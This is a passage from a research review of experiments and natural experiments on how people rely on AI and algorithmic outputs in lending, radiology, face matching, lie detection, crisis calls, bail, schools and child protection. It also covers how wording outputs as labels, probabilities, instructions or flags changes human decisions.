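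Participants in the cautious group may have learned only to be less extreme in general. A person who says 80% wherever they used to say 95% becomes better calibrated without learning anything new about blood cells. The group did not become better than the others at telling blasts from other cells, so a general shift toward less extreme answers probably explains much of the improvement. A caseworker who changed in the same way would be unjustifiably certain less often, but wouldn't find more fraud.

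The result also depends on how confident people are at the start. Cautious numbers helped overconfident novices, but the same display might harm an underconfident group. The paper cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with. Most were already overconfident, and their calibration became worse.

### Why a good display for deciding can be a poor teacher

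The loan specialists saw the label while deciding, so their accuracy depended on the model's predictions as well as their own knowledge. The novices gave their final estimates without the model's help. The first experiment therefore measures assisted decisions and the second measures learning, and a display can work well for one and badly for the other.

Novices who copied the blood-cell categories would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with roughly 70% on their own, but participants learned almost nothing from the categories about how certain to be. The experiment did not directly test assisted decisions, because in the second phase participants gave their own estimates before seeing the network's output.

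The cautious probabilities have the opposite weakness, because a reviewer who takes them at face value will underestimate how reliable the network is and may override it when it is right. This experiment therefore does not show that an agency that wants good decisions today should understate its model's confidence. The case for a cautious display is stronger in training, or wherever reviewers must record their own view before they see the output.

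### What could explain the different results

| | Loans | Fact-checking | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 loan specialists | 2,000 members of the public | 300 novices |
| Categories compared with probabilities | Above or below a cut-off | Three bands, each shown as a number | Blast or not |
| Useful information beyond the model's | None | Some, including from web searches | Not relevant, since the model was absent in the final test |
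| Outcome | Accuracy with the output on screen | Accuracy with the output on screen | Calibration and accuracy after the model was removed |
| Effect | 50% label 4 points better than the probability | No detectable difference | Only cautious probabilities improved calibration |

The blood-cell experiment measured something different from the other two, so it does not contradict them. The loan and fact-checking experiments do disagree, but part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Their estimates of the benefit of coarsening differ by 3.8 points, which is only about twice the standard error of that difference. The gap is smaller if the adjusted figure of 2.9 points is used for the loan specialists.

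If the gap is real, private information is the most plausible explanation. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-way signal would be the best display in their task if the aim were to make people follow the model. For the loan specialists, following the model was practically the same as being right. The fact-checkers could beat the model when it was unsure, so a display that made them follow it more would help them less. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, also uses AI-assisted lending to work out when coarsening improves decisions and when it necessarily leaves people short of the best possible outcome.

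The specialists may also have counted the same evidence twice, since a low credit score both makes an applicant look risky and lowers the model's score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this double-counting mathematically. People who double-count still benefit from seeing the model's output when they and the model use mostly different evidence. When more of the evidence is shared, a weak model can leave them worse off than having no model, and they benefit only if the model is good enough to make up for the double-counting.

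This fits part of the pattern, since the full probability clearly helped the fact-checkers, whose judgements overlapped little with the model's, but did not reliably help the loan specialists, whose information overlapped completely. However, Dreyfuss and Hoong separately tested how prone their participants were to double-counting, and the results did not predict who gained from the label. This is weak evidence against double-counting as the main cause, because the test was short and the group had 149 people.

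The number of categories also differed. The loan label had two, one for each side of the cut-off. The fact-checking label included a middle band, which stood for a 57% chance that a statement was true and so left the decision largely to the fact-checker. A two-way label might have changed the fact-checkers' decisions more, for better or worse.

Other differences between the participants are less convincing explanations. Both groups gave too much weight to their own judgement, so this bias can't explain why a label helped one group and not the other. In the fact-checking study, the bias came almost entirely from participants' overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the model. Professional expertise is also an unlikely cause, since the loan specialists with the least experience gained the most from AI.

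Researchers could test this more directly by giving some loan specialists a useful fact that the model lacks, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the advantage of the 50% label disappears.

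## Experiments with wrong, biased and accusing labels

The loan specialists and fact-checkers saw a real model's output, including its mistakes. In other experiments, researchers choose the mistakes. They attach wrong labels to some cases, use a model biased against one group, or show a label that accuses someone of lying, and then measure how often people accept the output. Most of these experiments were done before 2025 and used invented or older AI systems, so they are better evidence about reviewers than about the accuracy of current models.

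### Wrong categories in mammography

Radiologists sort mammograms into numbered categories using a standard system called BI-RADS. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, groups categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate and 4 and 5 as malignant. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as an early repeat scan for category 3 or a biopsy for category 4, but it is not a diagnosis. Each category covers a range of risks, so the numbers work like the labels "low" and "high".

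In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 categories were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
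|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of these cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to a needless biopsy.

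Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how accurate these radiologists would have been without one. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

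In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without an AI system's marks. On scans where the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the marks and 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. These numbers are small, but they suggest that experience can keep people from being misled by some false alarms.

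Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested whether it helps to have reviewers commit to their own view before they see the label. Their study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, involved six radiologists and 200 mammography examinations. The researchers moved a model's BI-RADS-like output by one category in 30% of cases. Radiologists who saw the output first followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 cases (36%). Those who assessed the images first abandoned a correct answer for the wrong category in 61 of 180 (34%). The second figure is clearer evidence of influence, because some radiologists who saw the output first might have made the same mistake without it.

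When the screen also showed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, both rates fell to between 17% and 18%. The heatmap session came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a category said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they missed and that they simply trusted it. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. These self-reported reasons may be incomplete, but they suggest that a label can make reviewers more certain without giving them any new reason to be.

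### "Same person" and "different people"

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) used signal detection theory to test whether a label changes people's ability to match faces or only their decision criterion.

In May 2019, 376 volunteers in Maryland judged 12 pairs of difficult photographs on paper, rating how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one on each page, and their instructions attributed this decision to a computer or to a human. Each pair had one label in half of the labelled booklets and the other label in the rest, so the labels were right only half the time, which the volunteers didn't know.

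| Label | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | Ability, *d′* | Criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' decision criterion, so they needed less evidence to answer "same" when the label read "same person" than when it read "different people". Their ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs (*d′*) did not detectably change. An earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, but distraction should have reduced *d′*.

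It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised the rate of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it was attributed to a computer and by 8.3 when it was attributed to a human. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone had said they didn't trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about a computer's.

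Switching the label had a small effect, about the same as evidence that raises the odds of a match by a third. That was too large for labels that were right only half the time, but it would be far too small for an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, because its "same person" label should multiply the odds by nine.

Labels may matter more when the evidence is harder to judge or there is less time to examine it. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces in the photographs were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on an algorithm when they have to hurry. A caseworker with an ambiguous file and a long queue faces both difficulties. The time pressure paper also notes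 that Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed the labels even after being told to ignore them.

### A verdict that someone is lying

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a credibility verdict given without reasons, in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a bonus for a convincing lie. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell the two apart. It was right 67% of the time. It detected 81% of the lies but also labeled 47% of the true statements as lies.

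In May 2023, 2,040 new participants each read one statement and judged whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and they earned £0.50 for a correct answer. A writer they accused of lying was no longer guaranteed a bonus. The algorithm output only "true statement" or "false statement", with no probability, explanation or error rate.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw the algorithm's verdict. In the other two, participants could request the verdict for £0.05, but one of these groups never received it and got a refund. Readers can calculate from the published rates how many liars and honest writers each group accused.

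| Access to the verdict | Participants who accused | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 40 of 255 | 58 of 255 | 46% |
| On request, but blocked | 23% | 55 of 255 | 63 of 255 | 48% |
| On request | 32% | 83 of 255 | 79 of 255 | 51% |
| Shown to everyone | 30% | 94 of 255 | 61 of 255 | 56% |

Without the algorithm, participants accused 19% of writers, and most of those accusations were wrong. In the group where everyone saw the verdict, the rate rose to 30%. That group accused 54 more liars than the group without the algorithm, but only three more honest writers. Unlike the random labels in the face-matching experiment, the verdict improved people's judgements, because it contained information that they couldn't extract from the text themselves.

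People who requested the verdict relied on it much more than people who saw it automatically. About a third of participants asked for it when they could. Of those who received it, 58% accused the writer, compared with 20% of those who hadn't asked. When the verdict was "false statement", 85% of those who had requested it made an accusation, but only 40% of those who saw it automatically did.

Most of the gap can't be due to suspicious people being more likely to ask. The blocked group was a check on this. Participants who asked but received nothing accused 28% of writers, while those who didn't ask accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

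The researchers suggest that an algorithm lets accusers shift responsibility away from themselves, but the experiment gives this idea limited support. Participants who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to request the algorithm's verdict. Participants who thought the algorithm would outperform them, or the average person, requested it more often.

Whether participants followed the verdict too much depends on how much harm a false accusation does. "False statement" was right 63% of the time, so someone who only wanted the £0.50 should always have accused after seeing it. But if accusing an honest person does twice as much harm as catching a liar does good, the formula *C*/(*C* + *B*) gives a cut-off of 67%, and the verdict alone doesn't justify an accusation. Participants who saw only the words "False statement" couldn't make this calculation.

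### The same bias as an instruction and as a flag

If a model is biased, the wording of its output may affect how much the bias influences the decision. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this between May and December 2021 with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in a mental-health emergency. They chose between medical help and the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent.

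The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. They had trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw its output worded as an instruction, "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw it worded as a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Comparison groups saw either an unbiased model's output in one of these forms or no AI output.

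The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means that the man's identity made no difference. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, that someone who called the police on 40% of white men would do so on 50% of African-American men in the same situations.

| What participants saw | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
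|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased model, as an instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased model, as a flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for the biased instruction differ reliably from 1. Participants showed no detectable bias on their own, and clinical experience didn't protect them from the model's bias. Adam and colleagues warn that stating race and religion directly in the text may have made participants more careful than a name, voice or photograph would have.

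The wording most clearly affected how closely participants followed the model. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds that participants did so by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among non-experts. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect on either group.

It is less clear that the flag helped people recognise the model's mistakes. Non-experts didn't reliably follow the unbiased model's flags either, so they may have avoided the bias by ignoring flags in general. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (odds ratio 1.57), but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable.

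The two displays differed in more than their wording. Under the instruction format, the model recommended either the police or medical help. Under the flag format, a call that didn't need the police had no flag, so participants often saw nothing from the model.

A "possible fraud" flag is closer to "risk of violence" than to an instruction, but an organisation can still attach consequences to it, such as pausing a payment, even if the person who reads it isn't persuaded. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing* cites research in which people with a mental-health flag in police records were more likely to be charged and spent longer in custody than people without one. The flag may not have caused this, since police may be more likely to flag people involved in serious incidents, but the finding is a reason not to assume that descriptive flags are harmless.

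### Hiring recommendations and labels shown to teachers

*BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI system and picked those it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. This agrees with the effect of Adam's biased instructions. However, the AI recommended particular candidates, so the result may not apply to a label such as "weak match".

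The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports a randomised experiment with 1,300 teachers. They reviewed student work that had been given a deliberately wrong grade, labelled as coming from either AI or another teacher. When that grade was too harsh, the unfairness remaining in the teachers' own grades was 22% larger with the AI label than with the teacher label.

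According to Silicon Canals, which examined the paper's tables, teachers tended to raise grades whatever the label. This corrected harsh grades but made lenient ones worse. Under the AI label, the unfairness was larger for harsh grades and slightly smaller for lenient ones. This would happen if teachers changed a grade less when they thought it came from AI. The source therefore seems to have mattered to these teachers, although it hadn't mattered to Howard's volunteers.

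Those labels described where a grade came from, but an "AI-generated" flag on an essay can amount to an accusation against the student. There appears to be no published experiment that randomly shows teachers such a flag and measures how it changes their judgement. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which the flags were often wrong. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Detectors have changed since then, so these error rates may not apply to current products.

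Adding a number to such a flag doesn't necessarily make it clearer. *Who Wrote This?* points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean that the essay is very probably AI-written, that the student very probably used AI at some stage, or that 98% of the text resembles AI writing. A teacher who picks the wrong meaning could accuse a student of something the detector didn't measure.

### When experts disagree about which label is wrong

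To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know when the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much this can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public collection that included expert grades. The researchers deliberately chose a mix in which, according to those grades, the AI was right about 35 images and wrong about 15.

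The researchers also had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently. This panel considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call positive or negative.

| Measure | Original grades, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Decisions that followed a wrong AI output | 15.6% | 7.8% |

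AI clearly helped when answers were scored against the original grades. The improvement was smaller when they were scored against the panel's grades, and it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. In the AI session, students first gave their own answer and then decided whether to change it. On the 23 images that the panel thought had no clear answer, they changed 116 answers to match the original grade and 26 away from it, so much of the apparent benefit came from these images.

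Even the kind of mistake depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain images. If they excluded these images or counted them as positive, every case of over-reliance was a missed case of disease. If they counted them as negative, most cases of over-reliance were false alarms. The panel's grades aren't necessarily better than the originals, since its members often disagreed with one another before discussing the images.

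The same problem could arise in a benefits office. If the official record of "fraud" consists of decisions by past caseworkers who had seen a flag, someone who correctly rejects a flag may look mistaken. A study based on that record would underestimate over-reliance.

### Would a number have prevented the mistakes?

The main objection to these experiments is that most don't compare a label with a number. Dratsch's radiologists, Howard's volunteers and von Schenk's participants might have followed a wrong probability just as readily. If so, the experiments show that advice influences people, rather than anything specific to labels.

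This objection applies only partly to Adam and colleagues, because they kept the model the same and changed how its output was worded. It also applies only partly to Pesapane's study, which compared the same wrong categories with and without a heatmap. But neither study included a group that saw a score. Baltay's students saw a label, a certainty figure and a heatmap together, so the results can't show which of these influenced the students. The loan and fact-checking experiments did compare categories with probabilities, but their main results average over all cases, including those in which the model was right.

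*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about Dratsch's suggestion of showing radiologists the probability behind each output as a possible safeguard. In the study, 10 experienced British breast-screening readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 10 to 100. For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

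That result could have occurred even if the readers understood the scores. The system showed no mark for areas that scored below 10, so the readers probably saw no number for a missed cancer and may have taken the missing mark as reassurance. Eye-tracking also showed that they looked at these images slightly less actively, making 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it.

With the system, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases in which it raised a false alarm, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the system marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on this image without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them in a way that a "suspicious" flag alone would not. However, every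 reader saw the cases without AI first, and the study had no group with unscored marks, so this remains a guess.

One of the main reasons for showing a score is to warn the reviewer about cases near the cut-off, where a calibrated model is most often wrong. Experiments with planted errors also don't test this warning. Dratsch's 12 wrong categories had no real scores behind them, and Pesapane's team shifted categories on purpose, so neither experiment can show how many wrong labels a radiologist would have rejected after seeing that the score was near the cut-off.

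## Natural experiments in courts, schools and child protection

Researchers can rarely assign labels to real defendants or pupils at random. However, some agencies have rules that give nearly identical people different labels, which is close to random assignment.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Suppose two defendants in Kentucky in 2012 have the same record, except that one once missed a court date for a traffic offence. That adds a point on the state's pretrial checklist, so he scores 14 and the other scores 13. The judge hears "high risk" for him and "moderate risk" for the other. If judges are much harsher at 14 points than at 13, one extra point of risk can hardly explain it, so the cause is probably something else that changes at the cut-off. This type of comparison is called *regression discontinuity*.

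Researchers measure the effect by plotting decisions against the score and looking for a jump. Suppose judges release 32% of defendants with 11 points, 31% with 12 and 30% with 13. On that trend, they would release 29% of those with 14 points. If they actually release 17%, the jump is 12 percentage points.

The method works only if people just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise alike. Staff who calculate the scores could make the two groups differ. Kentucky's checklist added two points for defendants without a local address confirmed by at least five people. An officer who made extra calls for a sympathetic defendant could lower her score from 14 to 12.

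A more common difficulty is that agencies attach advice to their labels. If "high risk" comes with the recommendation "detain", the jump combines the effects of the label and the recommendation. Kentucky introduced the labels before the recommendation, so researchers can separate the two effects.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. From March 2011 to June 2013, it used the same checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of each booking, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

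In June 2011, a new law recommended *lenient bail* (release without posting money) for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed more than 130,000 first bail decisions from this period. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. Recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Legislators recommended it for all scores below 14, so the recommendation reflected their wish for more lenient decisions rather than new evidence about risk.

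After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, so a general change in judges' attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

Albright also measured the jumps at both cut-offs, before and after the law.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law |
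|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Low- and moderate-risk defendants always received the same recommendation, or neither group received one. The 9.9-point difference at that cut-off is therefore Albright's estimate of how much a defendant benefited when the judge was told "low" rather than "moderate".

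This is consistent with earlier work by the economist Bo Cowgill on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. His 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, also used regression discontinuity. Albright cites it as showing that changing the risk label affects criminal proceedings.

The Kentucky data also suggest that judges, who did not hear the points, had trouble telling moderate-risk defendants apart. Within the low band, lenient bail became less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, but within the moderate band, judges treated defendants with 6 points much like those with 13. Albright's explanation is that a clean record is obvious on the phone, whereas a defendant with a few risk factors is hard to tell from one with several. Hearing the points might have helped judges distinguish between these defendants, but no group of judges heard the points,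 so there is no comparison to test this.

### Separating the recommendation from the label

At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the jump in the lenient bail rate grew from 6.5 percentage points before the law to 12.7 after it. The 6.5 points reflect the label and a difference in criminal history. About 60% of defendants just above the cut-off had a felony conviction, compared with 40% just below. Both differences existed before and after the law, so subtracting the earlier jump from the later one removes them. The remaining 6.2 points would be the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who got lenient bail.

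Before the law took effect, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their conversation. The law required them to consider it, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the label in cases where they previously would not have.

Albright uses the other cut-off, between low and moderate, to estimate how often judges used the risk levels before the law required them to. The recommendation is the same on both sides of this cut-off, so the jump there depends only on the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points once every judge had to consider the level. If judges who had not been using the levels responded to them like everyone else, the levels played a part in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

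Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" rather than "high", in percentage points. The law introduced that effect in the remaining 20% of cases, so the effect of the recommendation is

*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*.

The pre-law jump of 6.5 points limits how large *L* can be. Even if the label caused all of it, *L* would be 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1. The recommendation's effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cut-off.

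That range understates the uncertainty. It leaves out sampling error, and the figures from before the law cover less than three months. It is also valid only if nothing but the label changes between low and moderate. But a pending case added seven points to the score, so nobody with 6 points or fewer had one, while many people with slightly higher scores may have. Judges could have been reacting to the pending case itself. If that accounted for 5 points of both jumps, the label would account for 2.9 points before the law and 4.9 after, which would mean that judges used the levels in only 59% of cases before the law. The effect of the recommendation could then be as small as 1.7 points.

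Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk points, a check that doesn't depend on the 80% figure. Judges can see that these defendants are low risk without being told, so hearing the risk level should give them almost no new information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

### Why a recommendation without new information had an effect

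Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about risk from the recommendation, so the increase supports the idea that judges fear blame. Albright cites reports that judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

But fear of blame isn't the only possible reason. Some judges may have believed they ought to do what elected legislators had asked. Others may have found it easier to go along than to give a reason for refusing, although a couple of words were enough. In a summary of the paper on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says more broadly that recommendations may work by "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would cover all of these reasons.

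*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests the role of blame more directly by studying elections. It found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions soon returned to normal afterwards. The election gave the judges no new information about the defendants, but it made a mistake more damaging to them. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often brought little benefit to the public. Judges may instead have become stricter in general as the vote approached, which would also have led them to follow more recommendations to detain.

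Albright reports David Hausman's finding that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) released immigration detainees half as often after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. This looks like the Kentucky result in reverse, but the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from each change.

### When judges override the output

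Judges can also have information that the algorithm lacks, so they should sometimes overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well they do this, using data on 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It also showed a recommendation, the risk factors the algorithm used, and other details such as the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. A new-arrest score of 6 always led to a recommendation to detain.

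The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The displayed score also changed from 5 to 6 at that threshold, so the fall combines the effects of the score and the recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

It is harder to find out whether those overrides were good decisions, because a judge who releases more people will normally see more misconduct, even if she is excellent at telling who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

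That comparison depends on how many detained people would have missed court or been arrested if released, which nobody can observe. The researchers estimated this from differences between judges, since the court's rota assigned cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 18% of those released miss court or are arrested when judges release 90%, and 19% do when judges release 95%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 20% if judges released everyone.

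By this measure, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more successful judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

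These judges lost accuracy mostly by departing from the algorithm's output rather than by relying on it too much, even though the report they received listed the algorithm's risk factors. All of them received the full report, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with only the word "high". It also didn't compare them with judges who had no algorithm, so the display may still have improved their decisions.

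The result also depends on what counts as a good decision. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a fair standard. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. A caseworker's goals may be harder to measure. For instance, a caseworker who declines to investigate a frightened claimant may have reasons that a count of detected fraud leaves out.

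### Dropout labels in Wisconsin schools

The bail studies measured what judges decided, while research on Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System measured what happened to pupils later. The system uses income, race and other data to predict whether middle school pupils will finish high school on time. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list twice a year with a colour beside each pupil's name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

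In schools, a bad label such as red is supposed to help pupils by getting them more attention. If that attention works, pupils who score barely high enough for red should graduate at a higher rate than nearly identical pupils who get yellow.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to examine whether a worse label helped pupils graduate. Liu and colleagues summarise the findings as suggesting weak or null effects on student success. The study therefore gives no firm evidence of a benefit, although a small one remains possible.

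Teachers may have responded to the colours even if the labels had no detectable effect on graduation. A label can raise the graduation rate only if staff notice it and give the pupil extra help, and that help works. Suppose a red label makes a pupil 20 percentage points more likely to get help, and the help raises the pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points. The label then raises the graduation rate by only 1 point, which would be very hard to detect even though the label clearly affected what staff did.

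A label's effects could also cancel out. One teacher may give a red-labelled pupil extra lessons, while another expects less of the pupil and stops trying. Graduation rates wouldn't reveal either reaction, but records of what staff did could.

A prediction may help more when it comes with a plan for support. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Because the programme included advising, this result doesn't show that a label alone would help.

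In the published 2025 version of their paper, Perdomo and colleagues question whether individual predictions add much where inequality largely determines outcomes. If a school has too few teachers, for example, identifying struggling pupils more precisely won't give them the lessons they are missing.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Staff who answer child-protection hotlines decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline that had introduced an algorithm to help staff decide. A technical fault made the tool show some incorrect risk scores, so the researchers could examine how staff responded to its mistakes in real cases.

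Staff changed their behaviour once the tool was in use, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can resist an incorrect output in their ordinary work. In a later paper on the fault, the same team (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) call this kind of correction a "corrective override".

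A likely reason is that the workers had other evidence. If a caller describes a child with serious injuries and the screen shows a low score, the worker can easily see the conflict. Dratsch's radiologists, who often followed wrong categories, had little evidence besides an ambiguous image.

Technical faults may also be easier to catch than other mistakes. A score changed by a fault has nothing to do with the facts of the case and may clash with them. A model that works as designed can still be wrong when the facts themselves are misleading. For example, if a family has many old reports from a hostile neighbour, both the model and the worker may see a pattern of neglect. The hotline study therefore shows that people can notice when a score doesn't fit the case, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch errors that they and the model are both likely to make.

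Resistance was also partial, and it may not be typical of other workplaces. Albright describes a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence that judges imposed. By contrast, Liu and colleagues mention an employment service that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool to suggest the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, which limits the harm from a tool's mistakes but also the benefit from its correct suggestions.

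### How far the results apply

A jump at a cut-off shows the effect only for people near it. Kentucky's 30–40% increase applies to defendants with about 13 or 14 points, for whom judges could easily have decided either way. A judge may need no label to release someone with a clean record or detain someone with a long history of missed court dates. But a label might matter more when it contradicts everything else the judge has heard. Albright's comparison over time applies more broadly, to all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the greater use of labels.

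The systems were also simple and are now old. Albright notes that Kentucky replaced its checklist in July 2013, and a judge could have worked through its 12 questions by hand. The mid-Atlantic tool also added up points.

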